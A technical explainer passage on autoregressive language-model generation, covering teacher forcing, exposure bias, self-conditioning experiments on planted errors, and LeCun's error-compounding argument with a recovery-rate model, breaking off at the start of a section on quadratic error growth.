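# Autoregressive generation as a feedback loop: what changes when a language model reads its own output

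## What happens when a language model's output becomes its input?

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, write text by autoregressive generation. The model computes probabilities for the next word or part of a word, a selection step chooses one, and the program adds that choice to the model's input and repeats the process. Everything after the first word therefore depends partly on the model's own output. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from web pages and books, the input is instead existing text, which the model's predictions don't change.

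### Predicting one token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The prefix is all the tokens the model has as input when it predicts the next one, whether a person or the model wrote them. The model uses the prefix to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In a simplified example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for" and the four candidates for the next token are "all" (probability 0.44), "the" (0.33), "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08).

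The network's output ends there, one token ahead. The probability of a longer text comes from multiplying the single steps:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) conclude from it that writing one token at a time does not in itself limit what a model can write. A predictor with the right probabilities after every prefix would generate text with exactly the same statistics as its source. If generated text goes wrong, the model's probabilities were wrong after some prefixes, and it matters a good deal which ones.

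### Training on true prefixes

Pretraining takes a text position by position. At each position the model receives the true tokens so far, computes its distribution, and incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token. Over the whole text the loss is

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the text continues "all the". If the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, the loss for that word is 0.82 nats. If it then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77, the loss for that word is 0.26 nats. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights, the network's numerical parameters, to reduce the average loss.

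Now suppose the model had put most of its probability on "your" where the text has "all". The loss at that position would be higher, but the next prefix would still end in "all", because training continues from the true text whatever the model predicts. This method is called teacher forcing, and Bachmann and Nagarajan credit it to *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (Williams and Zipser, 1989), a paper on an older type of network.

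In teacher forcing, every prefix is available in advance, so a single pass through the network can score a whole text in parallel, whereas sampling has to go token by token, as Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*. This is a large practical advantage, but it means the model never trains on prefixes it generated itself.

### Generating from the model's own prefixes

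Generation starts from a prompt. The program computes the distribution for the next token, samples a token (draws one at random according to those probabilities), appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The basic procedure never deletes a token. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. In the textbook example, the program draws "all", and "the" then has probability 0.77 of being next. But 15% of the time it would draw "your" instead, and every later distribution would then depend on "So long and thanks for your".

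Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes a network's internal activations but not its weights. The same is true of text the model has just generated. Apart from the markers that chat systems insert between speakers, the prefix contains no record of who wrote what, and the network processes all of it in the same way.

Whoever runs the model chooses how the next token is selected. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prefix always leads to the same continuation. Temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and 10 flattens the four candidates to about a quarter each.

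Chain of thought uses this feedback loop by having the model write intermediate reasoning, then generate its answer from a prefix that includes that reasoning. In the notation of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the model samples a reasoning trace y given the goal and the observation, then samples an action given the goal, the observation and y. Both mistakes and useful intermediate results in y can therefore affect the action.

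### Generation as a decision process

Researchers often describe the same procedure as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a transition rule that determines the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In Han and Hu's formulation for text, the state is the prompt plus everything generated so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. The transition rule appends the new token to the existing text. The end-of-sequence token leads to a final state, where generation ends.

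Concatenation is deterministic, so all the randomness in a rollout comes from the model's own draws. Concatenation also keeps every earlier token, so each state contains its whole history, a property Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) call "accretive" in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. In driving, the usual example in this literature, a car that drifts towards the verge and steers back can end up in the same position as one that never drifted. But when a model writes an error and then corrects it, both stay in the text, and the model continues from both.

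In this vocabulary, teacher forcing is a case of behaviour cloning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions in the states that the expert visited. The expert here is whoever wrote the training text. Rohatgi and colleagues remark that the method "seemingly ignores the feedback loop" of generation. The worry about driving also applies. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that small early deviations can lead a learner into regions where it imitates less accurately. Whether errors must then grow with length is a separate and disputed question.

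Calling a language model a policy doesn't imply that it wants anything, because a decision process need not include a goal. Rohatgi and colleagues leave out any reward. Han and Hu add one, given only when the response ends, because they study reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to increase its reward.

When a language model can use tools, a program runs a web search or executes code and inserts the result into the prefix. That result depends on both what the model wrote and the state of the outside world. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, therefore replaces the fixed step with a probability distribution over next states. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) say that the state must then include tool results and memory as well as the response so far.

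### A source that writes only the letter A

A toy example shows what teacher forcing does not specify. A model is trained on a source that produces only the letter A. It has learned the source almost perfectly, giving A a 99% chance and B a 1% chance after any run of As. Its loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token.

The training loss does not depend on what the model does after a B, because no training text contains a B and so the sum has no term for a prefix with one. Suppose two models assign the same probabilities after every run of As. After a B, one goes back to A with 99% probability, while the other writes B forever. The two models have the same training loss, and the same loss on any fresh text from the source.

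The two models diverge quickly during generation. The chance that a rollout contains no B is 0.99 to the power of its length, which is 37% at 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 at 1,000 tokens. On average, the first B appears at token 100. In rollouts of 1,000 tokens, the model that returns to A produces about 10 Bs on average, while the model that sticks to B produces about 900.

More training would only make a B less frequent. If the chance of a B falls to 0.5%, the loss halves and the average wait doubles to 200 tokens, but what follows the B is as unconstrained as before. The problem vanishes only if the probability is exactly zero, which models do not reach. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the loss goes to infinity as the probability of an observed token goes to zero. When the training data doesn't establish which tokens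 are impossible, a model does better by leaving a little probability on all of them. They therefore treat a language model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a small, nearly uniform one.

Hewitt and colleagues also show the toy failure in a real but primitive 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting what followed them in its training text. They mixed its counts with a uniform distribution and sampled. One sample begins as a medical description, with "extensive erythema", and soon turns into a string of unrelated words and names. Once the uniform part supplies a word that never followed the preceding four, the new four-word history has no counts, so the model can draw only on the uniform part.

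The selection step can hide the gap. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a B falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,800, and greedy decoding never produces one. Truncation methods, which set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before sampling, would also remove the B. Hewitt and colleagues interpret these methods as attempts to recover the set of tokens the source could produce. In natural language, truncation can also remove valid tokens. After "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so the common rule of keeping only the most probable tokens that together reach 95% removes the surnames of all other people named Donald.

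The toy case is extreme compared with modern models in two respects. Real training text is full of typing errors, false statements and corrections, so it does include prefixes with mistakes. And a neural network, unlike a table of counts, applies what it learned from similar prefixes to new ones, so its behaviour after a B generalises, well or badly, from other text. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) warns of inconsistent behaviour when a model's input includes its own tokens, especially ones unseen in training. This mismatch between training and generation, and the harm attributed to it, are usually called exposure bias. The A/B source proves that a low training loss cannot rule out such harm, but experiments are needed to measure how much of it occurs in practice.

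### Three loops

"A model fed on its own output" can mean three different things, and they differ in what the output changes.

In the fixed-weight loop, the output changes only the text. This is ordinary generation, and its effects last as long as the prefix does. When generation restarts from an empty prefix, the chance of a B returns to 1%. The loop can also run across separate calls to a model. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, for 50 rounds. With greedy decoding and no change to its weights, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

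Training can create a second feedback loop, through the model's weights. Developers sample rollouts from a model, grade them, and use the results to update the model, which then produces different rollouts for the next round. Such data is called on-policy, a term for text, errors or training data that the model itself produced. Song and Zheng use the term strictly, excluding rollouts from earlier versions of the model. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes one variety, in which a stronger model grades every token of a weaker model's attempt. For the A/B models, training now includes prefixes that contain a B, so a grader can distinguish the model that returns to A from the one that stays with B.

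The remaining loop runs through the training data of later models. People publish generated text, and developers collect it, knowingly or not, for the next round of pretraining. A successor trained on the A/B model's published rollouts would learn from a source in which B is genuine text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to illustrate the drift this can cause. There is a 16% chance that ten rolls include no 2, and if the die is then reweighted to match those rolls, it can never show a 2 again. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a language model repeatedly retrained with no human text ends up producing a single outcome, while a mixture of human and generated text is safe as long as the generated share stays below a bound that depends on the task. Hardt (2026) is more optimistic. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, he proves that suitably regularised retraining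 converges towards whatever part of the data does not depend on the model, even if that part is small.

The rest of this report covers the loops through the text and through the weights. They are easy to confuse because most models in public use have been through both. A chatbot answering a question runs with fixed weights, but its developers have usually trained those weights on its earlier rollouts, so how it behaves after making a mistake may depend as much on that training as on pretraining.

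## Does training on true text leave a model unprepared for its own text?

The mismatch behind exposure bias is undisputed because it follows from how teacher forcing works. Whether it does harm is an empirical question, which experiments can address by testing whether a model predicts worse after its own text than after real text, and whether this gap widens as the text gets longer.

In most of the experiments below, researchers keep the model's weights fixed, change the prefix, and compare what the model writes next. They may replace the model's words with a person's, shuffle them, or insert mistakes.

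### Scheduled sampling and an early objection

Self-driving vehicle researchers had encountered the mismatch by the late 1980s. Two papers from 2015 made it a common concern in text generation. Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, a training method that replaces some tokens of the true prefix with tokens drawn from the model, and replaces more of them as training goes on. Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues proposed sequence-level training, in which the model generates complete outputs and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that score well.

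Both methods give the model practice on its own text, but Ferenc Huszár objected within the year that scheduled sampling trains a model towards the wrong distribution. Suppose a source writes AA half the time and BB the other half. With teacher forcing, a model can learn that the second letter always matches the first. At full strength, scheduled sampling always replaces the first letter with the model's own draw but still trains the model to predict the second letter of the real text. If the text is AA and the model draws B, it is trained to predict A after B. The draw is independent of the real text, so after either letter the target is A half the time, and the model learns to choose the second letter at random. Half of its output is then AB or BA, which the source never produces. If the first letter is replaced only half the time, a quarter of the output is still wrong.

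Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, makes the point more generally. By the chain rule, maximising the probability of the training text requires true prefixes, so a method that substitutes generated ones optimises a different objective. He also complains that papers proposing remedies judged them by small gains in ordinary test scores. Such gains can't show that the remedy fixed exposure bias, or that there was much of it to begin with.

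### Real prefixes against generated ones

In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure the harm directly. They trained a 16-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. Each test began with 20 words of a real article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 words that was either the article's real continuation or one the model had written. The model then added 20 more words.

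If exposure bias did serious harm, those last 20 words should have been clearly better after a real prefix, but they weren't. The ratio of the BLEU score (which counts short word sequences shared with reference texts) after real prefixes to the score after generated ones was 0.998 at a prefix length of 20 and 1.003 at a length of 100. Other measures of quality and diversity gave ratios no higher than 1.010.

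These scores ignore whether the new words fit what came before. He and colleagues therefore also compared next-word probabilities, which requires a source whose true probabilities are known. They used one language model as the source and trained a smaller, 4-layer model on its output. After each prefix they measured the distance between the two models' next-word distributions, then took the ratio

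average distance after the small model's own prefixes ÷ average distance after the source's prefixes

The ratio was 1.019 at 20 words and 1.009 at 100 when measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, and 1.005 and 1.000 when measured by total variation distance. The model predicted slightly worse after its own text, by 1 or 2% at most lengths, but the gap did not grow as the text got longer.

Human raters also found little difference between continuations of real and generated text. He and colleagues recruited 130 people online to score continuations from 0 to 5. The raters judged quality before they saw the prefix. With 60-word prefixes, average quality was 3.61 after real text and 3.59 after generated text. The average scores for how well the continuation fitted its context were 3.93 and 3.80, though a generated prefix is itself less coherent and so harder to fit.

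The same measures did detect cruder damage. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a real prefix, the BLEU ratio rose to between 1.06 and 1.11, and the distance between next-word distributions nearly doubled. Replacing 30% of the words with random ones lowered BLEU by about 10%. But the penalty shrank as the model wrote more text after a damaged prefix. In one example, a shuffled passage about an air force officer ended in a jumble of ranks, months and a compass point, and the model continued with grammatical sentences about a wing commander's victories. The researchers suggest that this self-recovery stops the small penalty from growing.

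In that example, the text recovered its grammar and topic. None of the tests checked facts, so a continuation about an invented wing commander counts as good. He et al. also point out that a model that ignored its prefix would pass their test, and that the result may not carry over from open-ended text to other tasks. In translation or dialogue, the test's design would itself be misleading. If the reference answer is "I watched a movie", a model given "I watched" already has half the answer, while its own valid reply, "I went to school", scores badly by comparison.

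### Is exposure bias just imperfect learning?

There is also a theoretical case for expecting little harm. In an earlier version of their paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He and colleagues note that minimising the teacher-forcing loss is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D(source ‖ model) = average of log [source(x) / model(x)] over texts x from the source

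Here model(x) is the probability that the model would generate the whole text x. The training objective therefore already depends on the probabilities of the model's own rollouts, even though every prefix in training comes from real text.

They also argue from a source that produces the strings AA, AB, BA and BB with equal probability. For exposure bias to be a serious problem, a model would have to begin with A most of the time and yet predict badly after A. But a model that predicts badly after A was presumably trained on few texts beginning with A, so it would also have learned to begin with A rarely. On this account, training makes a model more likely to generate the prefixes it can continue well.

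That seems right for prefixes that appear in the training data, whether often or rarely. It is less convincing for prefixes that never appear there, such as those with a B in the earlier A/B example. In that example, most 50-token texts would contain no B, so a test on short texts could easily miss the problem.

Schmidt treats the question as one of generalisation, meaning how well a model does on text it has not seen. Given enough capacity, a model trained by teacher forcing can match its training distribution, so any problem must lie in what it does beyond that distribution. Held-out loss is a poor measure of this because a test set contains only a sample of the good sentences, and probability given to a good sentence outside the sample lowers the model's score just as much as probability given to gibberish. Schmidt therefore uses "exposure bias" to mean a failure to generalise by some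 other standard, usually an unstated one, such as whether the output reads well. On this view, any remedies that work do so as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

If he is right, exposure bias should fade as models improve, with no need for special treatment. On fluency that is plausible.

### Longer texts, and what perplexity misses

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, looked at texts of up to 512 tokens and came to a less reassuring conclusion. Their subject was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, which continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikipedia articles. As a stand-in for the true source they used a copy of GPT-2 that had received further training on Wikipedia. The error after a given prefix is the average of

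log [o(w) / p(w)]

where w is a next token drawn from the stand-in, o(w) is the stand-in's probability for it and p(w) is GPT-2's. If the two agree, the error is zero.

Let ε be the average error per token on real prefixes, and R the total error over a text of length l when the prefixes are GPT-2's own. If a model did no worse on its own text, R would equal l × ε. The excess is the percentage by which R exceeds that. Arora and colleagues found that the excess grew almost in proportion to length, which means that total error grew nearly as the square of length. Its size depended heavily on how they selected tokens:

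| Selection method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search (keeps the 5 most probable partial texts) | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling from the tokens that together reach 94% | 49% | 22% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

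These figures are milder than "near-quadratic" suggests. An excess of 61% means that GPT-2 makes 1.6 times the error it would make without accumulation, while the theoretical worst case at 512 tokens is 512 times. The next section covers the conditions under which errors must grow that fast.

Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on real text, is the usual score for a language model. Across different text lengths, the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with its error on real prefixes, but only 0.40 with its error per token on its own prefixes. The gap that the A/B models illustrated therefore also appears in a real system. This result covers only one model at different lengths, though, so models with lower perplexity may still do better on their own text.

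The excess can be compared directly with the 1 or 2% that He and colleagues found, so the two studies do disagree. Text length explains some of the disagreement. If the excess rises in proportion to length, the 39% for plain sampling would shrink to about 8% at 100 tokens, which is still several times what He and colleagues found. The measures also differ. The logarithm in Arora and colleagues' measure has no upper limit, so a few texts that go badly wrong can dominate the average, while the distances that He and colleagues used are bounded. Arora and colleagues' stand-in is also only another language model, which has to score odd passages that no person wrote, whereas He and colleagues' source was correct by construction because the small model had learned from its output.

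How tokens are chosen matters most. He et al. tested only sampling, whereas the largest excess here comes from the two methods that always favor probable text. Sampling at temperature 1.2 draws more unlikely tokens than sampling at temperature 1, so it should produce stranger prefixes, yet its excess is the lowest in the table. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-2 does worse on its own text because that text is unfamiliar. The result and the last column of the table both fit better with the text being too predictable. Repetition also has its own causes, which a later section discusses.

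### Why text may be more forgiving than video

Exposure bias is a practical problem in video generation, where autoregressive models produce new frames from earlier ones. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a longstanding issue and addresses it by changing how the model is trained. During training, the model generates each frame from frames it has just generated, and the loss applies to the whole video. The resulting model streams video in real time on a single graphics processor, and its quality matches or beats that of much slower models.

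Huang and colleagues don't compare video with text, but text may suffer less because its tokens come from a fixed list. A video frame consists of continuous values, so a generated frame is always slightly off, perhaps a little blurred or tinted, in a way that no real frame is. The model then builds the next frame from the flawed one and adds new errors. In text, a small error in a token's probability doesn't alter the token itself. If the model gives "all" a probability of 0.40 when the true figure is 0.44, and then draws "all", the prefix is still exactly what a person might have typed.

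The errors that do get into text are of another kind, such as a wrong digit or a false statement. They look like ordinary text, and a model may have no trouble reading them. They can still affect what it writes next.

### A running total with planted mistakes

The evidence of harm is much stronger on tasks with one right answer at each step. Wikipedia prose allows many good continuations, but on these tasks a model can't recover merely by writing something fluent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user supplied words from the dictionary, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. With two words per turn, for example, "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31) make 57, and then "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring the total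 to −39.

The dictionary stays in the prompt and the user dictates every step, so the task needs no outside knowledge or planning. In the main experiments, the user gave one word per turn and the models replied with only the total, without reasoning first. The researchers tested the open model families Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion). All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

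Accuracy fell as the turns went by, even though an old mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. Models could look up a word or add two numbers almost perfectly over long runs when they had no total to maintain, so neither task was the difficulty.

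Models might get worse during a long conversation because of its length alone, or because it contains their own mistakes, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If length were the only problem, the share of errors would not affect accuracy.

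Errors in the history made a large difference. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell consistently further as the share of planted errors rose. Since the number of turns and the format stayed the same, the errors themselves must have caused the extra loss.

Increasing model size fixed only one of these problems. When the history was correct, accuracy at turn 100 rose steadily with size, and the models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect. But these models still became less accurate as the number of errors in the history grew. Sinha and colleagues interpret their results as showing that self-conditioning even increases with size, although accuracy that starts near 100% also has more room to fall.

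This counts against the view that exposure bias is ordinary imperfect learning and will fade as models improve. But self-conditioning may not be a failure of learning. Mistakes cluster in real documents. Someone who gets ten sums wrong on a worksheet will probably get the eleventh wrong too, and a good predictor should expect that. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest a link between the effect and in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Their prompts contain solved examples for the model to imitate, followed by its past answers in the same format.

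If that explanation is right, training did prepare the model for its own text. The model has seen plenty of text with errors in it, and it continues such text in the way that training rewarded. Scale should help if the problem is unfamiliarity, because a stronger predictor should cope better with strange prefixes, but it should hurt if the problem is faithful prediction, because a stronger predictor should follow a faulty prefix more closely. The experiment doesn't prove that faithful prediction is the cause, since it measured only how often the models erred, not why. A later section discusses whether a model treats its own statements as evidence.

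### Thinking before each answer

Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode, trained with reinforcement learning, in which they write a chain of thought before each answer. In this mode self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text in front of them towards getting the answer right. Or the cause may be that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves less of the model's past output in its input at each new turn. In the chains of thought the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

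The study can't separate these two explanations, because the thinking models differed from the others in both respects. In a further test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 models, in the ordinary mode, to reason step by step, and filled the history with generated chains of thought that contained errors. The models still self-conditioned, so writing out reasoning isn't enough to prevent it. But these models lacked that reinforcement learning and also had the old reasoning in view, so either explanation fits. A more informative test would leave the old reasoning in the context of a trained thinking model.

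Thinking models also show that a model can generate a long stretch of text and continue from it accurately. In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words in a single turn and looked for the longest list each could total with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 failed beyond six words. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If every step carried the same risk, GPT-5's result would imply about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps, though it was continuing from its own text at nearly every step.

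For models that don't think, the researchers tried two simpler fixes. One was a sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns. With Gemma 3 12B, accuracy improved markedly as the window shrank. This fits self-conditioning, but a shorter window also reduces the effect of context length itself, so the improvement may come from both. The window works in this task because the model needs only the last total from earlier turns. In a task where turn 90 depends on something said at turn 3, the window would hide information the model needs.

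Prompting the model at each turn to verify its previous total, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, worked less well. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, then collapsed sooner than without the checks, because checking used up the space available for text. Qwen3's thinking models hardly changed, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. A later section covers whether models can repair their own mistakes under better conditions.

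Outside such a controlled task, self-conditioning is hard to identify. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs, already annotated by another group, from three tests of AI agents: GAIA, which poses questions for a general assistant; ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text; and WebShop, which simulates online shopping. They looked for runs in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until it failed. They estimated that this happened in roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop. One WebShop agent got stuck in a loop of rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

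These percentages are weaker evidence than the results from planted errors. An agent that can't do a task will fail at it repeatedly whether or not it reads its earlier attempts, and nobody reran these cases with the mistakes removed. The researchers also acknowledge that judging which steps were correct is subjective in such tasks. The figures are best taken as an upper estimate of how often self-conditioning makes an agent fail.

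### Repairing and damaging a long answer

Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (July 2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, moved the experiment inside a single answer. They tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and the newer open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The six tasks, such as multiplying matrices or predicting the output of code, have long answers that a program can mark piece by piece.

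Across these tasks, a piece of an answer was much more likely to be right if the earlier pieces were right. When 15% of the preceding pieces were wrong, the chance that the next one was right dropped to about 50%. This correlation is weak evidence that early errors cause later ones, because a hard question produces errors both early and late. The scoring method also strengthens the correlation. A program compares the answer with the solution position by position, so a single omitted item shifts everything after it and can cause correct items to be marked wrong.

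Amit and colleagues tested whether errors cause more errors by editing models' partial answers. They used the simplest task, in which the model copies out a strand of DNA but swaps A with T and C with G. Models averaged only 38% on this task. Each letter of the answer depends only on the matching letter of the question, so editing one letter doesn't change the correct value of any other. The researchers corrected some wrong letters or corrupted some right ones in a model's own partial answer, then had the model write the next letter again. They compared the result with what the same model did after its unedited answer, for 4,910 starting points and about 51,000 prefixes in all.

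Corrupting earlier letters hurt the models' accuracy more than correcting them helped. Averaged over the range of edits, corruptions lowered the chance of a correct next letter by 23 percentage points, and corrections raised it by 12. For edits to the last ten letters alone, the figures were 24 and 6. After adjusting for the rest of the answer, corrupting those ten letters had more than six times the effect of correcting them. The correctness of the whole answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters, so the models were responding to the whole answer and not just to its most recent letters.

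The asymmetry makes some sense, because a corruption can disturb a model that was doing well, but a correction can't help one that has lost its place in the strand or could never do the task. Amit and colleagues caution that they inserted errors at random, and that a model's own errors may have different effects.

Length also lowered accuracy, separately from any earlier errors. Amit and colleagues call this effect bounded because 95% of it had occurred by about the 67th letter, but it was large. In their statistical model, when every letter so far is correct, the next letter has a 92% chance of being correct near the start of an answer but only 23% in the longest answers, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters. They did not vary length experimentally, so this estimate is less secure than the results of the edits. Still, it suggests that on this task a correct history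 keeps a model accurate only for a while. By contrast, the large models in the running-total task stayed close to perfect for 100 turns when their history was correct.

The two studies also seem to disagree about reasoning. Thinking models ignored planted errors in the running total, but Amit and colleagues report that models trained to reason are no more resilient to their earlier mistakes than other models. That comparison rests on the correlation, with its weaknesses, rather than on the edited answers. The procedures also differ. In the running-total task, the model reasoned afresh before every turn, whereas in a long answer it reasons first and then writes out the whole result without pausing to think between letters. If fresh reasoning protects a model, that protection would be missing while it writes a long answer. The edits could have tested this, but Amit and colleagues report the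 edits' effects only as averages over models, not separately for those trained to reason.

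## Must small errors grow with length?

In some of these experiments accuracy fell as the text got longer, and in others it hardly changed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that accuracy has to fall with length, and that autoregressive language models are therefore doomed. His one-line algebraic argument leaves out what happens after a mistake.

### LeCun's formula

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

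P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

In the A/B example, the chance that a rollout contained no B followed the same formula, so with e at 1% it is again 37% for 100 tokens. LeCun adds on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that the formula assumes a constant error rate at every position, independent errors, and no repair of errors. LeCun also treats all errors as equally fatal, so a clumsy word ruins an answer as much as a wrong diagnosis does. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called independence "a very strong assumption" but maintained that the drift is exponential.

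Independence actually matters less than it seems. Let eₜ be the probability that token t is wrong when all the tokens before it are right. By the chain rule, the probability of a flawless text is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

however the errors depend on each other. If eₜ never drops below some fixed value, this product shrinks at least exponentially. If eₜ falls as the text goes on, the product shrinks more slowly, and if all the eₜ add up to a finite total, it levels off above zero. So the argument really needs the risk to persist and the errors to be permanent. Self-conditioning doesn't affect the formula at all, because it starts after the first error, when LeCun already counts the answer as lost.

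The same algebra gives the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sinha and colleagues call this the horizon:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

where p is the accuracy of a single step. An accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. For small error rates H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

Sinha and colleagues use this to draw an optimistic conclusion from a pessimistic argument. Each doubling of the horizon replaces the single-step accuracy p with its square root, so as the horizon goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, p rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Anyone who tested only single steps would see progress slowing, even though the length of task the model could complete kept doubling.

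LeCun accepts that training lowers e. In the interview, he replied that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining prompts are too many and too varied to cover. That may be true, but it is a different objection from the one about length, because an unfamiliar prompt can cause errors in a short answer as well as a long one.

In LeCun's proposed redesign, the system would first search for an abstract representation of a good answer by minimising a score, and a simple autoregressive decoder would then put it into words. That decoder would still emit one token at a time, with some chance of error at each, so LeCun evidently expects those errors to be harmless once the system has decided what to write. On his own account, then, the trouble comes from making hard decisions while writing, and producing tokens in sequence is tolerable.

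### Adding a recovery rate

The A/B example from the first section shows how much error growth depends on recovery. The chance of a B after an A, e, was 0.01. The recovery rate, r, is the chance that the model returns to A after a B. It was 0.99 for one model and 0 for the other.

In the long run, the flow from A to B must equal the flow from B to A. If q is the share of tokens that are Bs, then

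(1 − q) × e = q × r, so q = e / (e + r)

With r = 0.2, q is 0.01/0.21, or about 5%. For a text that starts with A, the probability that token t is a B is q × [1 − (1 − e − r)ᵗ], which gives these figures:

| Recovery rate | Chance of a B at token 10 | At token 100 | At token 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

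The chance of getting through 100 tokens with no B is 37% in every row, so LeCun's formula is correct about flawless texts whatever the recovery rate. But it doesn't separate texts with one slip from ruined ones.

The 37% figure matters when every character must be right, as in copying out a password. If only the model's final state counts, as with the last line of a calculation, the model with r = 0.2 is right about 95% of the time at any length. Lowering e only postpones failure if the model can't recover. If it can, q is roughly e/r when errors are rare, so doubling the recovery rate helps about as much as halving the error rate.

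A real model's recovery rate isn't constant. Self-conditioning would lower it as mistakes accumulate, and the share of errors could then keep rising for much longer than in the table. A later section covers how models sometimes recover.

Miranda proposes taking a model whose output is checked by a strict program, such as the proof checker Lean, and plotting its success against length to see whether LeCun's curve or a two-state model with recovery fits better. If the two-state model fits better, Miranda argues, the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker, and there is no case for abandoning autoregressive models altogether.

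### How errors can grow with the square of length

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved the standard worst-case bound on error in behaviour cloning. Let ε be the learner's error rate on true prefixes and T the number of steps.

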